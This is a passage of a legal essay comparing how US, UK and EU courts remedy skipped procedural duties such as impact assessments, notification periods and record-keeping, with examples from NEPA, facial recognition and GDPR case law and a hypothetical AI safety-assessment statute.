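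Those facts favoured leniency on both counts, but the facts of the sugar case favoured it on only one. Without inviting comments, the Department of Agriculture had offered farmers surplus sugar from government stores if they ploughed under part of their crop. The court considered this a serious breach, but the farmers had already destroyed the crops and no order could bring them back. "The egg has been scrambled," the judges wrote, and they left the scheme in place while the department considered what to do.

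Judge Randolph, of the same court, objected in 1994 that a statute telling courts they "shall" set unlawful action aside gives them no choice. His reading fits the statute's words better. The practice survives mainly because judges have long had discretion over remedies, and because setting an action aside can have absurd results, as in the sugar case.

The agency still has to do the missing work. Daugirdas, in a law review article on the practice, cites a 1991 case in which the Environmental Protection Agency had adopted exemptions without proper notice and comment. The court left the exemptions in force but warned the agency to start the process afresh and give them no preference. That is hard to ensure. Daugirdas notes that by the time a rule is remanded, the agency may have closed its file and moved the staff to other work. People who benefit from the rule have no reason to press the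 agency to act quickly.

A court that leaves an agency's decision in place can still put some pressure on the agency by setting a date. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Potomac Alliance v. NRC* describes how judges let a nuclear plant keep its permission to store more spent fuel, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had not finished studying the environmental effects of long-term storage. The judges warned that they might lose patience if the Commission had not finished by 30 June 1983.

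### Environmental assessment without a penalty

American courts have had most of their practice with these remedies in cases under the National Environmental Policy Act, which became law in 1970. The Act requires a federal agency to prepare a detailed environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must consult other agencies and publish the statement, as the appeals court in Washington noted in an opinion reproduced by the National Indian Law Library (2021). The Act specifies no penalty for an agency that skips the statement or does it badly, and it doesn't provide for lawsuits, so challengers sue under the Administrative Procedure Act.

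In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the appeals court in Washington made the Act far more powerful than its text suggested. The Commission, which licensed nuclear power plants, required an environmental report to accompany each application, but the board that heard the application did not have to consider the report unless somebody raised an environmental issue. Judge Skelly Wright thought this made a mockery of the Act. He held that agencies must follow its procedures strictly, whatever the delay, cost or administrative difficulty. If an agency made a decision without weighing the environmental factors fully and in good faith, courts had a responsibility to reverse that decision.

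He did not claim that judges could choose the greener option. An agency that had considered the harm properly could usually go ahead, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The threat was delay, which can change a decision because governments fall, prices move and opponents organise in the meantime. The US Navy wanted to build a landing field in North Carolina, near a refuge where large flocks of swans and geese spend the winter. In *National Audubon Society* (2005, available on OpenJurist), an appeals court found the Navy's impact statement deficient and ordered a supplement. Until then, the court allowed some preparatory work but no construction. The Navy dropped the site in 2008 after years of local opposition.

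*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) made it harder to get such an order. The Department of Agriculture had allowed farmers to grow a genetically modified alfalfa without preparing an impact statement. Conventional growers feared that its genes would spread to their crops. A trial judge vacated the decision. He also banned nearly all new planting and barred the department from allowing even limited planting until the statement was ready.

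The Supreme Court overturned the two bans. It held that a challenger who proves a breach of the Act must still show irreparable harm and the inadequacy of other remedies, and persuade the court that the balance of hardships and the public interest favour an injunction. The Court added that vacatur, which nobody had appealed, might have protected the growers enough by itself, because farmers could not plant the crop freely until the department made a new decision. The department finished its statement in December 2010 and approved the alfalfa without restrictions the next month.

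The difference between vacatur and an injunction mattered in the dispute over the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The Army Corps of Engineers had let the company run the pipeline under Lake Oahe, a reservoir that supplies water to Native American tribes. The Corps prepared no impact statement, although the tribes' experts had raised serious concerns about leaks. Oil began to flow in 2017. In 2021 the appeals court in Washington held that the Corps should have prepared an impact statement and upheld an order vacating the permission.

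The company argued that the Corps would probably grant the permission again. The court said that when an agency has missed a basic step, judges should instead ask whether it could "justify its decision to skip that procedural step". Otherwise an agency could build first and study the consequences later. But the court cancelled an order to shut the pipeline down, because the trial judge had not applied the test in *Monsanto*. The Corps did not stop the oil either. By September 2023 it had published only a draft of the missing statement, and the company was still operating the pipeline under federal land without valid permission.

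### A railway and 3,600 pages

The Supreme Court moved further towards leniency in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, produced an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. The appeals court in Washington vacated the approval because the Board had said too little about extra drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast. Kranz and Perls (2025) report that the US Chamber of Commerce and energy interests were among those asking the Supreme Court to limit this kind of review.

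The Court ruled 8–0 for the railway, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. It held that the Board had to study the railway but not separate projects that might follow from it, and that judges should defer substantially to an agency's choices about what a statement covers. Justice Kavanaugh called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock" in his opinion, which Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reprints in part. Three justices agreed with the result but not with his reasoning.

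Kavanaugh also wrote that a breach of the Act does not always require a court to vacate the approval while the agency repairs its work, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes. He suggested that vacatur may be unnecessary unless there is reason to think the agency might reject the project after adding more to its statement.

The Court did not need this remark to decide the case, since it found nothing wrong with the Board's statement. But lower courts take such remarks seriously, and this one is hard to reconcile with the pipeline ruling. An agency that wants a project will nearly always say it would approve it again, and if judges believe that, a bad statement has little consequence for the agency. Judges can follow both rulings by applying Kavanaugh's remark only to flaws in an existing statement, which was his subject, and keeping the pipeline court's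 stricter approach for an agency that wrote none. Even then, his question seems too narrow, because a better statement might persuade an agency to move a track or add a safety valve without making it reject the project.

### The British version

English judges have always had some discretion to refuse a remedy. Since 2015 a statute has required them to refuse one if it is "highly likely" that the outcome for the applicant would not have been substantially different without the unlawful conduct. They may still grant one for reasons of exceptional public interest. This resembles the American rule on harmless error, except that a mere chance of the same outcome isn't enough to uphold the decision. In a 2020 case about a third runway at Heathrow, the Court of Appeal warned judges not to drift into assessing the merits of the decision when they apply the test. The Supreme Court later found that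 the minister had not acted unlawfully.

The 2022 statute on quashing orders also lets a court limit the damage by postponing the order's effect. A judge who does this must consider, among other things, who would benefit from quashing the decision, who has relied on it and what the public body proposes to do about the fault. A court could quash the day 21 approval with effect from six weeks later, giving the agency time to hear the consumer group and decide again. If the agency did nothing, the approval would end on that date, whereas under an American remand without vacatur it would normally continue until somebody went back to court.

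### Facial recognition in Cardiff

The English case closest to AI regulation ended with a milder remedy than either of these. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at about 50 events between 2017 and 2019. Software compared the faces of people passing by with a watchlist of people the police wanted to find. An officer checked any match before anyone acted on it. If there was no match, the system deleted the person's biometric data almost at once.

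Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watchlist, was near the cameras on a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair the following March. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020).

The judges first held that the legal rules for the system were too loose to justify interfering with people's privacy, because police policies left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

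This finding also undermined the force's data protection impact assessment. UK law requires the police to write one before they process personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The force's assessment discussed privacy at some length, but the force had written it on the assumption that its use of the system was lawful. As a result, it neither properly assessed the risks of giving officers so much freedom nor set out measures to deal with them.

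Finally, the police had breached the equality duty, which requires a public body to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. They breached it by never trying to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or with people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer, for commercial reasons, would not release details of the faces it had used to train the software. The police pointed out that an officer checked every match, but the judges replied that people also misidentify faces. The judges stressed that they had seen no clear evidence of bias in the software.

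Bridges lost his argument that the two deployments interfered disproportionately with his rights, because the benefits were potentially great and the effect on him was slight. He also lost his argument about a separate policy document, because the law requiring it was not yet in force at the time of either deployment.

The court made three declarations, one for each breach. It did not forbid the police to use facial recognition or order them to write a new assessment by a set date, and it awarded Bridges no money. It had no permit or licence to quash, because the police had started using the system without one. The force could use the system in public again once it had corrected the faults, and it would judge for itself when it had done so, at the risk of another lawsuit.

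The ruling still had an effect. The force did not appeal, and in 2022 the College of Policing, which sets standards for officers in England and Wales, issued national guidance on live facial recognition. The National Physical Laboratory then tested the software for the police, providing the inquiry that had been missing. Its 2023 report, published about six years after the first deployment, found no statistically significant difference in accuracy by race or sex at the settings the police used. At lower settings, the software wrongly matched Black people more often. Police forces now knew which settings to avoid, and South Wales Police went back to using the system.

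### Paperwork or punishment?

The main objection to lenient remedies is that they encourage agencies to decide first and write the assessment afterwards. An official who has approved a pipeline that already carries oil will find it hard to conclude that it should not be there. The alfalfa statement also ended in the approval the department had wanted from the start. If the worst outcome is an order to write a better report, a busy agency may sensibly treat the report as a chore.

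Defenders of leniency reply that vacatur harms people who did nothing wrong. The Commission's licensees, the sugar farmers and the customers of a new railway had no say in how an agency wrote its documents. Strict remedies can also encourage agencies to write too much. In *Seven County*, Kavanaugh complained that fear of litigation had led agencies to prepare ever longer statements. The one about the railway ran to 3,600 pages, and probably few people read it all. An agency that expects a judge to look for gaps will pad its report to close them, without making it more useful for the decision.

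The reply is strong for some third parties and weak for others. A farmer who ploughed under a crop at the government's invitation deserves protection. The pipeline company has a weaker case because it completed the line and put it into service while the tribes were in court. If judges count all money spent before the ruling as a reason not to vacate, they reward companies for building quickly. They could reasonably give less weight to what a company spent after a serious challenge began.

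The remedy should also depend on the kind of breach. If an agency prepared no assessment at all, it has not done what the law required, and vacatur is usually the right remedy, especially if a challenger sues before anyone has built anything. A gap in a long and mostly sound report rarely justifies vacatur. A remand with a deadline, like the one the judges gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, would protect people who relied on the decision and still give the agency a reason to finish the work, but only if judges are willing to vacate when the agency misses the deadline.

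## European Union law: failure to notify, assess or keep records

National governments carry out much of the European Union's law. Some EU rules require a government to notify someone, assess a risk or wait before it acts, without specifying what happens to a national law or permit if the government doesn't. National judges can refer such questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose answers bind them.

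Like the High Court of Australia in the television quota case, the CJEU looks at the wording and purpose of the duty. It also relies on the principle of effectiveness, under which courts should interpret and enforce EU law so that it achieves its aims in practice. Almost any penalty makes a duty more effective, so this principle encourages judges to supply one where the law names none, and they need other reasons to limit the penalties they supply.

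### An alarm that nobody had approved

A 1983 directive (an EU law that sets goals for national governments) is meant to prevent trade barriers before they arise. A country that plans a technical rule for products, such as a safety test or a labelling requirement, must send the draft to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and then wait, usually for three months, before adopting it. The wait is longer if the Commission or another country objects, or if the Commission plans EU legislation on the subject.

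In 1991 Belgium required burglar alarms to pass tests and gain official approval before sale, but it did not notify the Commission of the rules. A company called CIA Security sued two competitors for saying that the alarm it sold did not meet them. The competitors asked the court to stop CIA Security trading, partly because its alarm had no approval.

In the CJEU's *CIA Security International SA v Signalson SA and Securitel SPRL* (1996), Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom argued that the directive only governed relations between countries and the Commission, and that it attached no consequence to a breach. The court replied that "an express provision to this effect is not required". It reasoned that the directive protected free trade by having others check a rule in advance, and that this check would work better if a country could not enforce a rule it had failed to notify. National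 courts therefore had to refuse to apply such rules against individuals.

The United Kingdom objected that this would leave a gap in the law, which could be serious for safety rules. The judges replied that the directive had an urgent procedure for rules that could not wait. That is a fair answer for a government facing an emergency, but it does little to protect a householder who buys an untested alarm because officials forgot to notify the European Commission of a draft rule.

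The court also did not ask whether notice would have changed the Belgian rules. Belgium later notified a replacement, which it adopted in 1994 in nearly the same form. The main change, which the Commission had suggested, was to the article on alarms that laboratories elsewhere in the EU had already tested. CIA Security did not have to show that it would have benefited from this useful improvement. A British court would have looked more closely at the harm the breach had done.

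Courts refuse to apply an unnotified rule only where it would hinder the sale or use of a product. Otherwise, the rule remains in force. In *Lemmens* (1998), a Dutch driver accused of drunk driving pointed out that the Netherlands had not notified its rules for breath-testing devices. The CJEU held that prosecutors could still use his test result, because using it as evidence did not hinder the sale of the devices.

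### 648 litres of olive oil

Italy notified a law on olive oil labels in May 1998 at the Commission's request. In July the Commission announced that it would propose EU legislation on the subject, so Italy had to wait until May 1999. It brought the law into force in August 1998 anyway.

A month later, Unilever delivered 648 litres of extra virgin olive oil to Central Food. The labels did not comply with the new law, so Central Food refused to pay and told Unilever to collect the oil. Unilever sued for the price. In the CJEU's *Unilever Italia* (2000), several governments argued that ignoring the waiting period was less serious than failing to notify, and that only the Commission should be able to complain about it. The court disagreed, because other countries need that time to study a draft and suggest changes. It told the Italian judge to ignore the labelling law when deciding whether Central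 Food had to pay.

This is the European case closest to the 30-day statute, and the court treated the wait as an essential part of the procedure. But under the court's own rule, a directive cannot by itself impose duties on private parties, and Central Food, which had relied on a published Italian law, would lose its defence because the Italian government had not waited. The judges reasoned that the directive "creates neither rights nor obligations for individuals" and only removed the labelling law from the case, so that ordinary Italian law determined who owed what.

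That distinction is logically sound, but it would not have helped Central Food, because a buyer can read a national law in the official gazette much more easily than it can find out whether the government waited long enough before passing it. The Commission had at least published a notice of the original three-month wait, with a warning that courts could not enforce unnotified rules.

### Duties to inform and duties to wait

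In *Enichem Base* (1989), seven years before the alarm case, the court had refused to attach that consequence to a failure to notify. The Italian town of Cinisello Balsamo had banned shops from giving customers non-biodegradable bags. A waste directive required Italy to inform the Commission of such rules in draft, but it had not. The court held that this failure did not make the ban unlawful, and that manufacturers could not rely on it to challenge the ban.

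The judges in *CIA Security* explained the difference by what each directive required after a government gave notice. The waste directive required a government to inform the Commission of a draft rule but set up no procedure for reviewing it, and the rule could take effect without the Commission's agreement. The directive on technical rules barred a country from adopting its rule until the Commission and other countries had been given time to respond.

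Another Italian ban on plastic bags later fell under both kinds of duty. Italy notified its decree on 12 March 2013, adopted it six days later and published it on 27 March. In *Papier Mettler Italia* (2023), the CJEU held that this breached the directive on technical rules, since a government must notify a draft while it can still make substantial changes. The Italian government pointed out that the decree would take effect only if the notification procedure ended successfully. The court rejected this defence because publishing a ban can affect trade even before it applies, and companies need to know which rules are in force.

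A separate directive on packaging also required notice, but only as a "mere obligation" to inform the Commission, so breaching it alone would not have stopped Italy from enforcing the decree. The bag company had also asked for damages, and on that claim the court considered the ban itself rather than the late notice. EU law already allowed the sale of bags that met its packaging requirements, and the judges held that banning such bags could be a serious enough breach to make Italy liable.

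The test is easier to apply than a general inquiry into legislative purpose, because a judge can look for a waiting period and a procedure for reviewing the draft. Only a duty to wait suspends a country's power to act. That is a good reason to treat its breach differently from a failure to inform, even though the Commission needs information under both kinds of directive and may learn of a rule too late under either.

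### Online services and national AI laws

The court extended this approach to online services in a dispute about Airbnb. A French law of 1970 required estate agents to hold a licence. European Law Blog's *A regulatory conundrum in the platform economy, case C-390/18 Airbnb Ireland* (2020) recounts that prosecutors in Paris pursued Airbnb after a tourism association complained that it had no licence. Airbnb ran its platform from Ireland. Under the EU's directive on electronic commerce, a country must notify the Commission and the service's home country before restricting an online service based elsewhere in the EU. France had not done so.

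The CJEU's press release *France cannot require Airbnb to hold an estate agent's professional licence* (2019) explains that the judges followed the reasoning in the alarm case. Airbnb could rely on the missing notice against both the prosecution and the association's claim for damages. It made no difference that the French law was 30 years older than the directive.

A national AI law could fall under the duty to notify technical rules as well. Since a 1998 amendment, that duty has covered rules aimed specifically at online services, meaning services normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and on request. A subscription chatbot fits that description. Suppose an EU country barred developers from offering a new AI model to the public until 30 days after they had published a safety assessment, but forgot to notify the draft. A developer that released its model on day 21 could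 probably defeat any attempt to enforce the wait by pointing to the government's failure to notify.

National rules that only carry out binding EU law are exempt from notification. A statute that named the national authority responsible for the EU AI Act would be unlikely to need notification. Italy claimed this exemption for its olive oil law, arguing that the law carried out an EU directive on food labels. The court rejected the argument because the directive left countries considerable freedom over what to require. By the same reasoning, a country that added its own waiting period to the AI Act would probably have to notify that rule.

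The national rule might fail even if the state gives notice of it. The bag decree also failed because EU law had already fully settled which packaging companies could sell, and an AI developer might make a similar argument about the AI Act. Rules for online services based in another EU country face a further problem, because the CJEU held in *Google Ireland* (2023) that the exception in the electronic commerce directive covers measures against particular services, not general rules for a category of them.

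### Aid paid early and a quarry without an assessment

EU countries must notify the Commission of planned state aid, such as subsidies to companies, and may not pay it until the Commission has cleared it. In the French salmon case of 1991, fish traders challenged a charge that funded support for the fishing industry. The CJEU held that paying aid before clearance affects the validity of the national measures behind it. National courts must apply the consequences under their own law, which can include ordering the recipient to repay the aid. Later clearance does not make the early payment lawful.

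That strict rule was awkward when the Commission later approved the aid, because a country might recover the money only to pay it again. In *CELF* (2008), about subsidies to a French book exporter, the court held that national judges need not order full repayment in such cases, but must make the recipient pay interest for the time it held the money before approval. The interest removes roughly the advantage that the breach created, which courts can rarely do as precisely when an agency approves a product nine days early.

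In *Wells* (2004), the authorities approved new conditions for working an old English quarry without the environmental assessment that an EU directive required. The court held that they had to remedy the omission within the limits of their powers, for example by revoking or suspending the approval until they had done the assessment. Alternatively, they could compensate Delena Wells, who lived near the quarry, if she agreed.

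The court left the details to English law, within two limits. National procedures must not treat claims under EU law less favourably than similar domestic claims, or make EU rights practically impossible or excessively difficult to exercise (the principle of effectiveness). The court held that Wells could rely on the directive even though stopping work would harm the quarry's owners, because the duty to assess was the state's and the harm was only a side effect of enforcing it.

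### An asylum file without proper records

The court was much less willing to add a consequence in a case about record-keeping. In May 2019 a man identified in the judgment as UZ applied for asylum in Germany. The migration office rejected his application based on an electronic file on him. He challenged the decision in court in Wiesbaden, and the office sent the judges the file through an official electronic mailbox.

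The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep a record of how they use personal data. Organisations that share control of the data must also agree who is responsible for what, unless legislation settles it. The Wiesbaden judges asked the migration office for both documents, but it produced neither a complete record nor an agreement. The judges worried that reading the file would involve them in unlawful processing, and thought they might have to annul the asylum decision.

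In *UZ v Germany* (2023), listed in one case database as *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte electronique judiciaire)*, the CJEU held that neither omission made the processing unlawful. UZ therefore had no right to have the data erased or restricted on that ground, and the German judges could use the file without his consent.

The court first looked at the text of the GDPR, which contains a complete list of legal grounds for using personal data, such as consent or a public task. Keeping a record is not on the list. The two duties also appear in a section on general obligations, separate from the basic principles. Breaching them carries a maximum fine of €10 million or 2 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, compared with €20 million or 4 per cent for the basic principles. The judges took this difference as a sign that legislators considered breaches of the two duties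 less serious.

They then considered the purpose of these duties. Records and agreements help to protect people's privacy, but a missing record does not by itself show that anyone has violated it. JD Supra describes a contrasting case. Schufa, a German credit agency, kept information about people's discharge from bankruptcy for three years, although the public register kept it for only six months. The court held that Schufa had no legal ground for keeping it that long, so the processing itself was unlawful.

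In principle, UZ could still complain to the data protection authority, which could order the migration office to bring its processing into line with the law. He could also claim compensation for any damage. The authority could not fine the office because German law bars fines on public bodies. The court did not think this made the GDPR ineffective, since the regulation lets each country decide whether to fine public bodies.

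These remedies are weaker than they appear. A missing record rarely causes damage that anyone can prove, so the likely result is an order to create it. A person who wants a court to forbid future breaches may have to rely on national law. According to MLex's *GDPR provides no judicial remedy to stop further unlawful data processing* (2025), the CJEU has since held that the GDPR itself does not provide such an order for someone who has not asked for erasure.

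The ruling is still sensible on its facts, because erasing an asylum file could destroy evidence that the applicant needs. Poor records can also hurt an organisation because, as the court repeated, it must be able to prove that it handles data lawfully. If UZ had disputed the legal ground for using his data, the migration office would have had to prove its case without a complete record.

The same reasoning probably applies to the data protection impact assessment, the document that South Wales Police got wrong. The duty to write one is also outside the basic principles and carries the lower fine. A claimant could reply that an organisation must finish this assessment before it starts processing data, and must first consult the regulator if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. That looks more like the duty to notify and wait in the alarm case than like a duty to keep records. But the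 claimant would still have to explain why a missing assessment makes processing unlawful when it has a valid legal ground.

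## Who may sue, and which remedies a regulator may add

Unilever and the asylum seeker in Wiesbaden were already in court over something else when the skipped step became an issue. Anyone who wants to start a lawsuit over a skipped step needs a legal right to do so. A private person's right to sue for breach of a statute is called a private right of action, and many American statutes impose duties without mentioning one.

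The Administrative Procedure Act largely solves this problem for the duties of federal agencies, but it doesn't apply to companies or state governments. Suppose the invented statute put the duty on the manufacturer instead: "A manufacturer shall publish a safety assessment 30 days before selling a product." If the manufacturer starts selling on day 21 of those 30, the consumer group must persuade a court that the legislature meant to let people like its members sue. Otherwise, it must rely on a regulator to act.

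### From Borak to Sandoval

In *J.I. Case Co. v. Borak* (1964), a shareholder complained that his company had won approval for a merger by sending out a misleading statement before the vote. A 1934 statute banned such statements but gave shareholders no express right to sue over them. The U.S. Supreme Court let him sue anyway, relying partly on a section that gave federal courts jurisdiction over suits to enforce the statute's duties. It also thought private suits were necessary because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined more than 2,000 of these statements a year and could not check every fact. Justice Clark added that courts could provide a remedy for a merger that had already happened, as well as declare the law or give orders about the future.

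That reasoning has few limits, because private lawsuits help to enforce almost any law. The Supreme Court began to retreat from it in the 1970s. In *Touche Ross v. Redington* (1979), the Court refused to allow a suit on behalf of a failed brokerage's customers against the firm's accountants. The statute required brokers to keep records and file reports, but the Court found nothing in it that gave customers a right to sue.

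*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) completed the Supreme Court's retreat from inferring private rights to sue. Alabama gave its driving test only in English, and Martha Sandoval argued that this breached federal regulations against practices with a discriminatory effect. The Court held, five to four, that private people could not sue to enforce those regulations. A statute creates a private right only if it uses "rights-creating" language aimed at a particular class of people. Language about the person regulated is not enough. If Congress has provided another way to enforce the duty, courts take that as a sign that Congress did not want private suits.

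Under this test, the consumer group would almost certainly lose, because "A manufacturer shall publish" identifies only the company that must act. The group would have a better chance with "Every buyer has a right to read a safety assessment 30 days before a product goes on sale", although both sentences require the same conduct. The old practice of searching procedural statutes for negative words also made results depend heavily on wording.

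An injured buyer might still be able to sue for negligence under state law and use the missing assessment as evidence of carelessness. But the buyer can do so only after suffering an injury that the assessment was supposed to help people avoid. A legislature can also expressly rule out private suits over a duty, as California did when it reserved the penalties in SB 53, its AI safety statute, for the state's attorney general.

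### A patient who could not choose her clinic

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) began in 2018, when South Carolina excluded Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid programme because the organisation performs abortions. Medicaid pays for low-income people's healthcare, and the federal government covers on average more than half of the cost. In return, each state must promise that "any individual eligible for medical assistance" may obtain it from any qualified provider willing to treat them. Julie Edwards, a patient who wanted gynaecological care from Planned Parenthood, sued the state official in charge.

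She sued under Section 1983, an 1871 statute that lets people sue state officials who violate their federal rights. She therefore did not have to find a right to sue in the Medicaid statute, but she still had to show that that statute gave her a federal right. The Court held, six to three, that it did not. It contrasted the Medicaid provision on providers with a law on nursing homes that expressly gives residents a "right to be free from" certain restraints. The Medicaid provision was item 23 in a list of 87 requirements for state plans, and it set out what the state had to promise the federal government.

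If a state doesn't substantially comply, the federal government may withhold some or all of its Medicaid money. Edwards's side argued that this threat was unrealistic. The Court answered that excluded providers could appeal through state procedures, and that Congress could create further remedies if these were inadequate. But withholding the money would not help Edwards. Federal officials also have a good reason not to do it over a single clinic, because it would take healthcare funds from patients like her.

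### Who may ask a court to undo a contract?

A statute can state the consequence of a breach without making clear who may ask for it. In 1940, Congress passed one law for investment advisers and another for investment companies, such as mutual funds. Both provided that contracts made in violation of the law "shall be void".

In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), a shareholder in a property investment trust sued the firm that advised it. He alleged fraud and sought damages and rescission, which undoes a contract and returns what each side paid, under the law on advisers. All nine justices agreed that the law allowed a suit for rescission. They reasoned that if Congress had declared a contract void, it must have expected that someone could ask a court to treat it as void.

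Only four justices would have allowed damages. The majority pointed out that Congress had expressly authorised private suits for damages in each of its earlier securities laws and had left them out of this one. An investor who rescinded the contract could therefore recover the adviser's fees, but not the money lost on bad investments. As with invalidity and fines, a judge can tell from the word "void" what to do with the contract, but the word doesn't provide for compensating an investor for the adviser's poor choices.

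A year later, Congress rewrote the parallel clause for investment companies, replacing "shall be void" with a rule that an unlawful contract is normally unenforceable. If someone has already performed the contract, "a court may not deny rescission at the instance of any party" unless denying it would be fairer and consistent with the law's purposes.

In *FS Credit Opportunities Corp. v. Saba Capital Master Fund, Ltd.* (2026), the activist investor Saba used this clause to challenge rules that several funds had adopted to limit the votes of very large shareholders. The law requires every share to carry equal voting rights. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the clause gave Saba no right to sue. Justice Barrett read the clause as an instruction to judges about a remedy, which applies only once someone has sued on another legal basis. The SEC is the law's main enforcer, and Congress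 had expressly created two private rights to sue elsewhere in the law.

Justice Jackson replied that in 1980 Congress had added the word "rescission", which the Court had used in *Transamerica* the year before. Two congressional committees had also written that they expected courts to keep allowing private suits, because the SEC had too few staff to pursue most violations. Barrett answered that 57 committee members don't speak for Congress, and asked why they hadn't put a right to sue in the bill if they wanted one.

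The dissent gives the more natural account of the amendment, though the question is a fair one. It would be strange for Congress to make rescission harder for judges to refuse and, in the same sentence, take away the main way of asking for it. The equal voting rule is still binding. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advised its clients that the SEC may enforce it and that shareholders can still bring claims under state law. A party sued on an unlawful contract can also raise the violation as a defence. But a shareholder whose voting power a fund has cut may have to wait for the SEC to act.

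The Court has also retreated from allowing damages for breaches of the Constitution. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), it let a man sue federal drug agents who had searched his home without a warrant, although no statute allowed such a claim. It extended this to two other situations by 1980 and has refused every extension since. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), an innkeeper near the Canadian border said that a Border Patrol agent had pushed him to the ground and then retaliated when he complained. The Court held that judges should not create a claim for damages if there is any reason to think Congress might be better placed to decide. Such a reason nearly always exists, so *Bivens* now has little effect outside its original facts. The Court also thought the Border Patrol's internal complaints process was an adequate alternative, although the innkeeper had no right to take part in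 it.

### Standing to complain about a procedure

Even with an express right to sue, a claimant in federal court needs standing, which requires a concrete harm that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. This test is hard to meet when the defendant skipped a procedure, because hardly anyone can prove that a proper report or hearing would have led to a different decision.

The Supreme Court relaxed the standing test for people who sue over a skipped procedure in a footnote to *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). If a procedure exists to protect someone's concrete interest, that person can sue without proving that following it would have changed the result. The Court gave the example of someone living next to the site of a proposed dam, who could challenge the failure to prepare an environmental impact statement even though the agency might license the dam anyway and the dam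 might not be finished for years. Someone at the other end of the country could not sue, because the dam would not affect their concrete interests.

The environmental group in *Lujan* sued because US agencies no longer had to consult wildlife officials when they funded projects abroad, and it lost. Two of its members had visited places that such projects might affect and hoped to go back some day, but had no definite plans. The statute allowed "any person" to sue, but the Court held that Congress could not give everyone standing to insist that the government follow the law. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a narrow majority added that losing a chance to comment is not, on its own, enough harm to give someone standing. The Forest Service had stopped inviting comments on small timber sales, and the groups that sued could not identify a member whom a particular sale would affect.

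*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied similar limits to a claim against a company. TransUnion had wrongly marked people's credit files as possible matches with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. Congress had given consumers an express right to sue over inaccurate files, and the case covered 8,185 people. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could recover for the inaccuracy, because the false label in the other files had not yet harmed anyone.

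A duty to publish is slightly easier to enforce. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing to seek information about a political group's donors and spending because they claimed the law required the group to disclose it. If the manufacturer published no assessment, a member of the consumer group who was deciding whether to buy the product could make a similar argument. After *TransUnion*, she should also explain what she would have done with the information. If she had the full assessment for 21 days and needed nine more, it would be much harder for her to identify a concrete harm.

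The relaxed test applies only to standing. The neighbour of the dam may have standing without showing that a proper statement would have changed the outcome, and still lose because the agency's error was harmless. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some allow more people to sue.

These limits keep judges from hearing general complaints about the government from people it has not affected. But some duties exist to inform the public at large, and the more people a duty benefits, the harder it is to find one person with a distinct loss when someone breaches it.

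### A power to stop is not a power to collect

A regulator can usually sue because a statute names it as the enforcer. But it can seek only the remedies the statute allows, and regulators have often tried to read old powers broadly.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, may ask a court for a "permanent injunction" against unfair or deceptive business practices. For about four decades, lower courts also let it use this power to recover money. In one case, a trial judge ordered Scott Tucker, whose companies misled people about the cost of short-term loans, to pay $1.27 billion.

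The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this use of the power in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). The statute allows the FTC to seek an injunction against a person who "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. An injunction controls what that person does from now on, while repayment concerns what they have already done. Congress had also let the FTC recover money under other sections, with conditions. If no specific rule forbids the practice, the FTC must first win an administrative case against the company and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC could have avoided both conditions if "injunction" included repayment.

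The SEC had more success under a statute with broader wording. When Congress created it in the 1930s, the SEC could ask a court only to forbid future violations. From the 1970s it persuaded judges to order disgorgement, the surrender of unlawful gains, although no statute mentioned that remedy. Over time, the amounts often exceeded the defendant's profits, and much of the money went to the US Treasury.

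In 2002 Congress allowed the SEC to seek "any equitable relief" for the benefit of investors. Equitable relief means the remedies that English courts of equity developed for cases where money damages were not enough. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held that this phrase includes disgorgement, but only within equity's traditional limits. The defendant surrenders only net profits, and the money should generally go to the victims. Six months later, Congress explicitly authorized the SEC to seek disgorgement.

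In *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court settled one of the questions *Liu* had left open. Ongkaruck Sripetch had run frauds involving at least 20 cheap stocks, and the SEC wanted him to surrender more than $4.1 million. He argued that the SEC first had to prove that investors had lost money. The Court unanimously disagreed, because disgorgement, unlike damages, is based on the wrongdoer's gain rather than the victim's loss. It cited a 1936 Kentucky case about a man who charged tourists to visit a cave, about a third of which lay beneath his neighbour's land. The neighbour had no entrance to the cave and had lost nothing, but the Kentucky court awarded him a third of the profits.

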